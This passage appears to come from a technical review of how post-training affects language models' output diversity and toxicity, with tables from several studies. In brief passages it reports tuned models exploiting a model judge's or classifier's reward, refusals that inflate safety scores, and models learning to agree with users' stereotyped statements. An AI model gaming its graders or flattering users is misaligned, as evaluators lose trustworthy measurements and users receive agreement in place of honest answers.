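The most common answer gains probability without being any better. The effect grows as the bias gets stronger or the KL penalty weaker.

The estimate α = 0.57 must be divided by the answer's length before it is used in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of n tokens, the exponent should therefore be 1 + α/(nβ). At β = 0.1 this is 2.1 for answers of 5 tokens and 1.06 for answers of 100 tokens, compared with 6.7 without the correction. For the summaries in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, with roughly 40 tokens and β = 0.05, it is about 1.3. A bias of the estimated size could therefore reduce the variety of short answers considerably, but it is probably too weak to explain most of the loss in longer ones.

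The derivation also uses π_ref for two different models. Typicality was measured with a pretrained model, but the KL penalty is normally computed against the SFT model, whose outputs may already be less varied.

Typicality bias also doesn't readily explain words like "nuanced". The base version of Llama almost never used that word when continuing the same abstracts as the Instruct version, so a bias towards text to which the base model assigns high probability should have kept it rare. The bias better explains stock plots and jokes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, five separate requests for a joke about cars produced the same pun about a fork in the road.

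### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for several answers, typically five, with a probability for each. The reasoning is that even a model with very little variety has a different most likely reply for each kind of request. The most likely reply to a request for one joke is the stock joke, while the most likely reply to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a distribution, which may resemble what the model learned in pretraining.

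Their proof shows that such a reply could reproduce the pretrained distribution if the probabilities in it are accurate. In one favourable test, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet generated for US states were close to the frequencies of the states' names in a pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

For creative writing, Zhang and colleagues generated 30 answers per prompt with each method and measured embedding-based diversity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality. Each cell gives diversity and then quality, both out of 100:

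| Model and task | One answer at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, poems | 10.6, 68.6 | 10.6, 65.6 | 15.2, 63.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, poems | 13.4, 65.6 | 22.2, 66.4 | 28.2, 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, poems | 12.4, 48.7 | 24.2, 41.5 | 28.0, 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1, jokes | 27.0, 84.3 | 58.0, 83.3 | 60.2, 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, jokes | 19.8, 84.3 | 53.0, 78.1 | 56.8, 76.4 |

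Across creative tasks, asking for a list of responses with probabilities made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. Most of the gain on jokes came from asking for a list, while the whole gain on GPT-4.1's poems came from the probabilities. Human ratings of diversity on a four-point scale followed a similar pattern. Jokes scored 1.83 with direct prompting, 2.93 with a list and 3.01 when probabilities were added, while poems scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

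The quality of Gemini's poems hardly changed, while GPT-4.1's fell by 5 points and Llama's by 7. Asking for the answers over several turns often helped. It raised the quality of GPT-4.1's poems to 69.6, slightly above direct prompting, with a diversity of 16.2. A user who wants only one poem still has to wait for five and pay for them all.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the diversity of Tülu 3 70B's outputs on the poem task at each training stage. The pretrained model's diversity was 45.4%. With direct prompting, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so each stage removed about half of the remaining diversity. With Verbalized Sampling, it was still about 30% after DPO. The tuned model could therefore still produce much of the variety that was missing with direct prompting.

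### Later tests of the remedy

Other researchers have confirmed that asking a model for a distribution can produce more answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), asking 300 times for one travel destination produced only two different places, while asking once for a distribution produced about 35. This shows that the model can name many destinations, but not that its probabilities match what travellers would choose.

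The request for probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.4% of the possible answers on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% on GPT-4o, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%. Moving the request for probabilities from the system prompt to the user's message made more difference than the probabilities themselves, raising coverage to 93.8% on Llama and 87.2% on GPT-4o.

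Prompting also does not bring out all the variety a model can produce. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts or sampling were not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) later put some layers of the pretrained network back into tuned models and repeated its comparison with ordinary tuned models using Verbalized Sampling prompts. In all three model families tested, the restored models gave more varied answers under these prompts, and precision stayed high.

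## Diversity among outputs of acceptable quality

Shypula and colleagues compared models at different stages of training using effective semantic diversity, their measure of diversity among outputs of acceptable quality. On programming tasks, preference-tuned models produced more distinct working programs than SFT models, even though their working programs repeated one another more often.

### Testing programs by running them

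Programs suit this kind of measurement because a computer can check both their quality and their meaning. Shypula and colleagues adapted 108 problems from CodeNet, a collection of programming problems and solutions, by removing each problem's goal and leaving a description of the input, an example and an empty function to complete. One task supplies sets of four real numbers without specifying what to compute from them. Each model wrote 32 programs per task under each of three prompts: one without worked examples, one with two examples, and one with two examples that describe the program before giving its code.

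Each task has at least ten test inputs. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a value. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they return the same outputs on all the test inputs. For example, a program that adds up a list with a loop has the same meaning as one that calls Python's built-in sum function, but a program that multiplies the numbers has a different meaning. The score for a task is the number of distinct meanings among the valid programs, divided by the number of programs written.

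Suppose that models A and B each write ten programs. Three of A's are valid, and all three differ in meaning. Nine of B's are valid, and grouping them by meaning gives five groups, of sizes 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 3 | 9 |
| Distinct meanings among them | 3 | 5 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 3/10 = 0.30 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Share of valid pairs that differ | 3/3 = 1.00 | 31/36 = 0.86 |
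| Share of all pairs that are valid and differ | 3/45 = 0.07 | 31/45 = 0.69 |

Model B's valid programs are more repetitive than Model A's, but a user who asks for ten programs gets five distinct valid ones from B and only three from A.

The last two rows use a pairwise distance. For K programs g₁ to g_K, it is

D = [2/(K(K−1))] · Σ d(g_i, g_j), summed over pairs i < j

where d is 1 if both programs are valid and differ in meaning, and 0 if they share a meaning or neither is valid. Shypula and colleagues need this version to compare valid programs alone. The simpler score tends to fall as the number of programs grows, because later programs increasingly repeat earlier ones, so it would penalise a model for having more valid programs. The pairwise score has no such trend. On valid programs alone, it estimates one minus the collision probability that Skobelev and colleagues use.

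The paper's main text scores a pair with one valid and one invalid program as 1, but its appendix scores it as 0, as the table does. The appendix rule fits the purpose better, because under the main text's rule a model that wrote one valid program five times and failed five times would score 0.56, slightly more than model A's 0.53, although it offers the user only one idea. The two rules give the same score when all the programs are valid.

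### More working programs, but more repetition

The comparison of training stages mainly uses Tulu 2 and Tülu 3, whose developers published SFT and DPO checkpoints built on Meta's Llama models. For Tülu 3, they also published checkpoints from a later reinforcement learning stage. The table gives the change from SFT as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

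| Measure on programs | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share valid | +0.51 | +3.19 | +0.97 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.39 | +2.49 | +0.77 |
| Syntactic diversity | −0.90 | −2.43 | −1.30 |
| Lexical diversity | −0.63 | −1.20 | −0.83 |
| Embedding-based diversity | −1.52 | −2.29 | −1.86 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the first two for DPO. Lexical diversity is EAD on four-token sequences. Syntactic diversity counts distinct fragments of the programs' syntax trees, with variable names standardized so that renaming a variable does not add diversity. Preference tuning therefore made programs more alike in wording and structure but increased the number of different things they did.

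When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, the result for semantic diversity reversed, with pairwise diversity lower than under SFT (d = −3.12 for reinforcement learning and −1.31 for both methods together). In the full comparison, the higher share of valid programs had therefore more than made up for the repetition among them, as with model B. The differences in wording and syntax were small and no longer significant, which suggests that much of the lost variety in both had come from invalid programs.

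The large effect sizes for reinforcement learning rest on limited evidence. Shypula and colleagues avoid pairing Tulu models with Meta's own chat models, so only three reinforcement learning models have an SFT counterpart, which gives nine pairs across three prompts. The p-value of 0.004 is the lowest their test can give for nine pairs, so the reinforcement learning model must have scored higher in every pair. But the pairs are not independent, since each model appears under three prompts and two of the three models share an SFT checkpoint.

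The reinforcement learning stage may not have caused this gain either. Shypula and colleagues label each model by the last or most aggressive method used to train it, so their reinforcement learning models may also have been trained with DPO. When the two stages were compared directly, they did not differ significantly in effective semantic diversity (d = −0.14). The smaller effect for DPO in the table can't be fairly compared with the effect for reinforcement learning, because the DPO average includes the older Tulu 2 models.

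Released checkpoints also differ in training data. Each stage of Tülu 3 adds new prompts and answers, so a model might write more valid programs after DPO because it was trained on more or better code, not because of the training method. One could separate the effects of data and method by continuing SFT on the preferred answers from the same pairs and comparing the result with DPO. Shypula and colleagues used existing checkpoints, so their results describe these training pipelines and don't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

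### What counts as good enough

The quality test is lenient, because a program only has to run and return something. A model that wrote 32 functions that each returned a different number from 1 to 32, whatever the input, would get a perfect score. A stricter test that required programs to do something interesting might give a different ranking.

The test for meaning can also overcount differences, because Shypula and colleagues compare the type of each output as well as its value. Two programs that compute the same numbers count as different if one returns a list and the other a tuple. In a further experiment that largely answers this objection, they told the models to return a list of fewer than 1,000 integers and rejected any other output. Effective semantic diversity was again higher after preference tuning than after SFT (d = 1.04), and higher still after reinforcement learning (d = 3.14).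 In this version, however, DPO had a small but significant advantage over reinforcement learning.

Which model offers more usable variety also depends on the number of samples. If models A and B each wrote 30 programs instead of ten, A would have about nine valid ones. If those all differed while B's valid programs still used only five ideas, A would offer more usable variety. A user who can easily discard failures may therefore prefer a less reliable model with a wider range. Shypula and colleagues used 32 samples throughout and say further work should test whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

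### Stories and the model judge

Stories have no test inputs, so Shypula and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to judge them. They took 100 prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit, and had the judge rate the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories. The distance between two stories is

d(g_i, g_j) = V(g_i) · V(g_j) · (1 − Sim(g_i, g_j))

where V is quality and Sim is similarity, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This formula has no threshold. Quality enters twice, so doubling the quality of both stories quadruples the distance even if they remain equally similar. The measure thus gives a lot of weight to the judge's taste, and models tuned on preferences may be good at satisfying it.

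In the paper's significance tests, preference-tuned models had higher effective semantic diversity on stories than SFT models (d = 1.54), but the scores for individual models in its appendix do not support this result. The table gives those scores, out of 100 and averaged over the three prompts, for Llama 3.1 8B and the Tülu 3 models built on it.

| Stage | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective semantic diversity | Lexical diversity |
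|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 | 97.9 |
| SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 | 98.7 |
| DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 | 98.9 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 | 99.0 |

SFT doubled effective semantic diversity, but the later stages left it almost unchanged because higher quality and greater similarity offset each other. The other models show a similar pattern. DPO scored higher than SFT in six of 12 pairs, and both averaged 16.9. Reinforcement learning scored higher than SFT in only four of nine pairs. These scores are incompatible with a large and significant gain, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The appendix supports the more modest conclusion that preference tuning made the stories better and more alike, with little change in usable variety.

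Post-training did not raise effective semantic diversity for every model. In the same appendix, Meta's chat models scored lower than their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons. The judge also gave some of the chat models lower quality ratings than the base models, which is odd for capable chat models and may mean that the prompts did not suit them.

Preference tuning did make the wording of stories more varied, but only slightly. In the table, the lexical score rises by 0.3 points out of 100 from SFT to reinforcement learning. The effect size is large (d = 1.48) only because lexical scores hardly differ between models. Every model scores close to the maximum because sequences of four tokens rarely repeat in fiction.

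Shypula and colleagues also tested three smaller sets of ten prompts each. Effective semantic diversity rose from SFT to preference tuning on creative writing (d = 0.62) and argumentative writing (d = 0.49), but not significantly on brainstorming (d = 0.15). Wording became more varied only in creative writing. The judge's quality criteria for that set included originality and avoiding clichés, so the quality rating partly measured novelty. Shypula and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's scores are harder to interpret than a test of whether a program runs, and easier for a model to exploit.

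### Where diversity falls in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers released the checkpoint from every stage of training, along with the data. Karouzos and colleagues used 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, to find where output diversity falls. They come from one base model and belong to three lineages:

- Think models learn to write out their reasoning before answering. Their SFT data consists of about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models.
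- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT starts from the Think SFT model and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT.
- RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks. They removed any written reasoning, so the scores cover only the final answers. The next table shows how embedding-based diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

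| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

In the Think lineage, little diversity remained after SFT for DPO to remove, but in the Instruct lineage, DPO removed almost a quarter of the base model's diversity. Looking only at the Think models would therefore suggest that SFT caused the loss, while comparing the Instruct models before and after DPO would show that preference tuning had a substantial effect.

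SFT can both reduce and restore diversity, and the Instruct figure for SFT combines the two effects. The Instruct lineage starts from the Think SFT model, so its average diversity first fell from 100 to 38, then rose to 62 when SFT continued on the broader data. DPO and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 34.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the embedding-based scores on four of them:

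| Task | Base | Instruct: SFT, DPO, final | Think: SFT, DPO, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.45 | 0.28, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.35 | 0.33, 0.16, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.08 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.54 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.20 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.20 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.17 | 0.11, 0.14, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 |

DPO had its largest effect on the Instruct model's news summaries, where it removed 70% of the remaining diversity. On school mathematics, DPO slightly increased diversity, but the reinforcement learning stage then cut it by almost half.

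Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between lineages mainly to the SFT data, because two related teacher models cover a narrow range of answers and a model that imitates them well has the same narrow range. They also argue that DPO changes a model less when both answers in a pair already resemble what it would usually write. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody varied the SFT data while holding everything else fixed. The two lineages also differ in their starting checkpoints and their DPO pairs, and only the Instruct lineage used some pairs judged by a GPT model. Karouzos and colleagues therefore say that the point at which diversity is lost varies with the data, and they leave direct tests of the data to future work.

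Reasoning before answering might also have made the Think models' answers less diverse, so the researchers tested the models without it. They report that diversity did not recover, which is true for most tasks but not for summarization. Without reasoning, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.32 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 for summaries of CNN/DM news articles. The judged quality of the news summaries also dropped sharply, so some of the recovered diversity may have come from worse summaries.

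### How much of the lost variety was error

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether post-training reduces diversity only by removing wrong answers or also by removing alternative correct ones. They measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all answers and among only the correct ones. If post-training had only removed mistakes, diversity among correct answers would not have changed. The table gives the share of the overall drop that remained among correct answers.

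| Task | Share of the drop that remained |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, almost all of the lost variety came from incorrect answers, while on IFEval most of it was among acceptable answers. The comparison requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, so a weaker model's score depends more on easy prompts, and this bias is hard to avoid.

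These programs are not directly comparable with those of Shypula and colleagues, whose tasks leave open what the program computes. HumanEval and MBPP specify the function, so all correct programs should behave the same way and can differ only in how they are written. On these benchmarks, a model's programs can become less varied without omitting any ideas that a user asked for.

Variety among correct answers can still be useful. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers and keep the most frequent. On MATH-Algebra, RL-Zero trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% of single answers right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and a vote over 16 samples raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. On HumanEval, the Think model solved more problems than Instruct with a single attempt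 (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%).

RL-Zero's 93% also looks less impressive when output quality is considered. Its models solved 50–61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. On stories, the RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but a model judge preferred them to the base model only about half the time. The final Think and Instruct models lost 63% of that diversity but were preferred in more than 97% of comparisons.

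From SFT to DPO, the Think model's stories became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. Their EAD, a lexical measure, rose from 0.73 to 0.83, while their embedding-based diversity fell from 0.24 to 0.21. The stories in Shypula and colleagues' study changed in the same directions, though the lexical measure there barely moved. A purely lexical measure would not detect that the plots were becoming more similar.

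On some questions, no test can separate wrong answers from acceptable alternatives. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on PRISM, a set of conversations covering contested topics, and found that the final models had lost about 78% of the base model's diversity. A judge can reject incoherent answers, but a higher average rating would not show whether the missing answers expressed minority opinions. Embeddings would not show this either, since they measure how far apart the answers are, not which views have disappeared.

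## Toxicity after preference tuning

How much preference tuning reduces toxic output depends on how directly the training signal concerns toxicity. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) found in *More RLHF, More Trust?* that training on general-purpose preference data hardly changed toxicity scores. Training aimed at reducing toxicity has usually cut them by about half or more.

### General-purpose preferences

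Li and colleagues started from pretrained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and from LLaMA-7B. They ran SFT on the preferred replies from about 100,000 pairs in Anthropic's HH dialogues, then applied PPO and DPO separately to each SFT model.

The test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Li and colleagues chose about 1,200 "challenging" openings, which easily lead to toxic continuations, and another 1,200 nontoxic ones. They ran each set with two system prompts, one asking the model to align with human morals and one inviting rude and disrespectful language. For each opening, they sampled five continuations of up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 0.5 and scored them with Perspective API. They report expected maximum toxicity, calculated from five continuations instead of the usual 25.

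With challenging openings and the benign system prompt, toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell after PPO or DPO. Li and colleagues call these fluctuations not significant. The net change varied between models and was probably within the margin of error. Results were much the same in the other three settings. The paper shows the scores only in charts.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. The preferred replies had an average toxicity of 0.13, and 5.7% of them scored above 0.5. The rejected replies averaged 0.18, and 8.6% scored above 0.5. SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred replies, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO also use the contrast with the rejected replies, which lowers toxicity, but not necessarily enough to cancel the rise from SFT. The average difference of 0.05 is a weak signal in data where labellers were also choosing for helpfulness.

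The explanation for the fall in toxicity is more convincing than the one for the rise. The preferred replies have an average toxicity of 0.13, which is low compared with what pretrained models tend to write after prompts chosen to provoke abuse, so we might expect imitating these replies to reduce toxicity. Repeating SFT without the toxic replies would test whether those replies caused the rise.

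Reduced variety may also have contributed to the fall, because it tends to lower expected maximum toxicity. One measure of variety is the perplexity of a model's own outputs, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. For LLaMA-7B, it was 6.10 after SFT, 5.72 after PPO and 5.94 after DPO. It also fell during preference tuning in all three Pythia models. Li and colleagues consider the reduced variety dangerous, because a more deterministic model repeats the faults in its training data more reliably.

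### An instruction to be respectful

InstructGPT was also about as toxic as GPT-3 unless it was instructed to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread roughly evenly from harmless to highly toxic, with and without this instruction. The table gives the average Perspective score of the 175-billion-parameter models.

| Added instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
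|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

An instruction to be respectful made no difference to GPT-3's toxicity score but lowered InstructGPT's. With that instruction, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. An instruction to be biased raised InstructGPT's average toxicity to 40% above GPT-3's. Preference tuning had therefore made the model better at following instructions about tone, whether respectful or biased, but had not made it avoid abusive language in general. This result fits the training data, for which Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user.

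Human ratings supported the classifier's results. Labellers judged continuations of 1,729 openings and found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction, but about equally toxic without it.

SFT lowered toxicity in this experiment but raised it slightly in Li and colleagues' models. The training examples may explain the difference, since InstructGPT's SFT model learned from demonstrations that OpenAI's labellers wrote, while the HH replies came from a language model.

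### Toxicity as the reward

A more direct method is to reward low toxicity. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* with GPT-2 large, a pretrained model with no SFT stage. They trained it on openings from RealToxicityPrompts using PPO with a KL penalty, with Perspective API in place of a learned reward model. In the simpler version, the model receives a single reward of 1 − P(y) at the end of the text, where P(y) is the text's Perspective score.

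In the fine-grained version, the model receives a reward after every sentence, equal to the drop in the running score:

r_j = P(y₁…y_{j−1}) − P(y₁…y_j)

Suppose the running score is 0 before the text begins and 0.05, 0.45 and 0.40 after the first, second and third sentences. The rewards for the three sentences are −0.05, −0.40 and +0.05, which add up to −0.40. A single reward for the whole text would be 0.60. The two totals always differ by 1, so both methods rank complete texts identically if later rewards are not discounted. However, the per-sentence rewards attach most of the penalty to the sentence that caused the problem.

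Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of up to 48 tokens for each test opening. The table gives the highest toxicity score among each opening's four continuations, averaged over the openings. It also gives the share of distinct two- and three-token sequences, and the perplexity under the larger GPT-2 XL, which measures fluency (lower is better). GeDi and DExperts are earlier methods that steer GPT-2's choice of tokens without retraining it.

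| Method | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.192 | 9.58 | 0.947 | 0.931 |
| GeDi (steering) | 0.154 | 24.78 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| DExperts (steering) | 0.136 | 22.83 | 0.932 | 0.922 |
| PPO, one reward | 0.130 | 11.75 | 0.943 | 0.926 |
| PPO, reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 | 0.949 | 0.932 |

Sentence-level rewards reduced maximum toxicity by 58%, with almost no change in perplexity or n-gram diversity. A single reward reduced it by 32% and made the text somewhat less fluent.

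These diversity scores are a weak test, however. They don't measure variety of meaning, and nearly every short sequence in a 48-token text is distinct anyway, so the scores can't differ much.

The toxicity result is also circular, because Perspective supplied both the reward and the final score. A model trained this way may learn to avoid whatever Perspective penalises, including text that readers would not mind. Scores from a second classifier or from people would be a stronger test.

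### How DPO lowers toxicity inside the model

DPO can also reduce toxicity sharply when the preference pairs contrast ordinary text with toxic text. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) built 24,576 such pairs for GPT-2 medium, using Wikipedia sentences as prompts. The preferred continuation was the model's ordinary output, and the rejected one came from the same model while a classifier steered it towards toxic language. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On the 1,199 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

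Lee and colleagues then examined the model's internal activations to find out why toxicity fell. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, to distinguish toxic comments from others. The probe was 94% accurate, and its weights define a direction in the activations that corresponds to toxicity.

They then examined the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which consist of many units called neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's running internal state, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates. Some of these vectors point in the toxic direction and make swear words or insults more likely.

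After DPO, these vectors and the model's other parameters were almost unchanged, so the model still represented abusive language, but the toxic neurons activated less strongly. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers had together shifted the model's internal state away from the region that activates these neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were so small and widespread because the KL constraint discourages large departures from the original model.

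Later work supports the idea of many small changes but suggests that toxic neurons play a smaller role. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They then ran each original model with only its 256 most toxic neurons set to their average activations after DPO. This should have reproduced most of the fall in toxicity if those neurons were its main cause. The perplexities in the table are converted from the paper's logarithms.

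| Model | Toxicity, before and after DPO | Perplexity, before and after DPO | Share of the fall from toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545, 0.210 | 21.8, 23.3 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496, 0.241 | 7.0, 14.7 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488, 0.245 | 100, 172 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507, 0.191 | 5.8, 7.5 | 16.5% |

Most of the effect came from small shifts spread across the network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the rest contributed more, and the net effect was a fall in toxicity. Some of the helpful shifts came from neurons that push away from toxicity becoming more active. When Yang and colleagues copied the activations of all the neurons whose toxic contribution had fallen, they reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect on Llama and more than all of it on GPT-2 and Mistral.

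Fluency losses varied much more between models than safety gains did. Perplexity rose by 7% for GPT-2 but doubled for Llama. Word overlap with the real Wikipedia continuations hardly changed for any model, so DPO did less damage by this measure than by perplexity.

Li and colleagues also used DPO and challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but found almost no net effect on toxicity. The most obvious difference is that Lee and colleagues built their preference pairs to differ in toxicity, while the pairs in the HH data that Li and colleagues used differed in many other ways too. The baselines also differ, because Lee's and Yang's teams applied DPO directly to pretrained models, without an SFT stage that might have changed toxicity first.

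### What toxicity scores miss

The size of the reduction in toxicity also depends on the classifier. Lee and colleagues scored GPT-2 medium with Perspective, and Yang and colleagues used Detoxify, a classifier based on the BERT language model. On the same openings, DPO lowered the model's score from 0.453 to 0.208 (54%) with Perspective and from 0.545 to 0.210 (61%) with Detoxify. Differences in how the teams sampled text may explain part of this gap.

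Classifiers can also wrongly flag a topic or dialect as abusive because of their training data. If comments about a minority group are more often abusive in that data, the classifier treats a mention of the group as evidence of toxicity. The same can happen with a dialect if labellers mark it as rude more often. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier research in which attempts to reduce toxicity made models worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because of such correlations. The problem is more serious when the classifier supplies the reward, since a model can then get a higher reward by avoiding the topic or dialect.

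Refusals lower a model's average toxicity score without improving its other answers. Suppose a model's answers have an average toxicity of 0.30, and it begins to refuse half of all prompts with a message that scores 0.02. If the remaining answers still average 0.30, the overall average falls to 0.16. Short or broken outputs can also lower the score. Labellers rated InstructGPT's SFT baseline the least toxic of the models, but they also found that it continued the openings least well, and they preferred it least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that its outputs were very short or degenerate. Toxicity results should therefore include a measure of output quality and, for harmless prompts, the number of refusals.

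The opposite error occurs when a harmful answer is polite. In an example from the HH data that Li and colleagues print, a person asks whether morning or night would be better for stealing from a shop. The rejected reply calmly recommends night, because of the security cameras. It contains no insult or swear word, so a classifier trained to detect rudeness has little reason to give it a high score. Preference tuning could make such replies rarer without changing measured toxicity. (Janiak and colleagues found that PPO and DPO models accepted fewer harmful requests than their SFT baseline, which is a separate question from how rude the answers were.)

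Toxicity scores can also stay level while other kinds of harm increase. For example, a model can agree with a demeaning statement without using abusive language. Li and colleagues asked their models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about demographic groups. The rate of agreement rose from below 40% before tuning to above 80% after PPO or DPO, with most of the increase coming from SFT. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with users. However, the models also became better at recognising immoral actions. The share they failed to identify as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO.

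More recent safety tests often measure whether a model carries out a harmful request, and their results can differ from toxicity scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) compares the two measures on requests for hate speech from SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions. It tests two open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, at successive stages of supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, so the results are about the measures and not the effects of preference tuning. Llama complied with more of the benchmark's unsafe requests as training went on, but the average toxicity of its hate-speech answers changed little. One answer counted as compliance was essentially harmless. Mistral's answers had an average toxicity of only about 0.3 after fine-tuning, but some were highly toxic. The scores come from only one fine-tuned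 version of each model and may not be typical, but the examples show why researchers need to know both how often a model complies and what it writes when it does.

Comparing the toxicity of new and older models will soon become harder because Perspective API is closing. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers users no direct help in moving to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement and documents how heavily researchers depend on it. The toxicity scores for InstructGPT, and those from Li's, Wu's and Lee's teams, all came from Perspective. To compare a new model with these older ones after the closure, researchers will need the old outputs or a working copy of the old models so that they can score both sets of outputs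 with another classifier.

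## Training for quality and diversity together

Developers can reward variety directly during training, much as Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO. Other remedies are less direct. Verbalized Sampling changes only the prompt, and a stronger KL penalty, which should have protected variety, reduced it in Kirk and colleagues' PPO runs. But rewarding variety could encourage random text, which is as varied as text can be, so training also needs a way to withhold that reward from bad answers.

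### Grouping answers by meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduce DARLING, which adds a diversity reward to GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers and a reward model scores their quality. A classifier then judges, pair by pair, whether the answers mean roughly the same thing. Li and colleagues trained this classifier on 1,000 human-labelled pairs. On 100 further pairs, it matched the human label 78% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did when asked directly.

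An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning:

Div(y_i) = [1/(n−1)] · Σ d(y_i, y_j), summed over all j other than i

where n is the number of answers and d is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. The training reward is the quality score multiplied by this number, r(x,y_i) · Div(y_i). As usual, GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

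Suppose a user asks a model for a joke about programming and the model writes four answers. A and B both play on the two meanings of "bug", C is a different joke, and D is gibberish. The quality scores are invented.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Product | Quality minus average | Product minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bug joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.28 | +0.12 |
| B: bug joke, reworded | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.53 | +0.18 | +0.05 |
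| C: different joke | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.08 | +0.22 |
| D: gibberish | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.53 | −0.38 |

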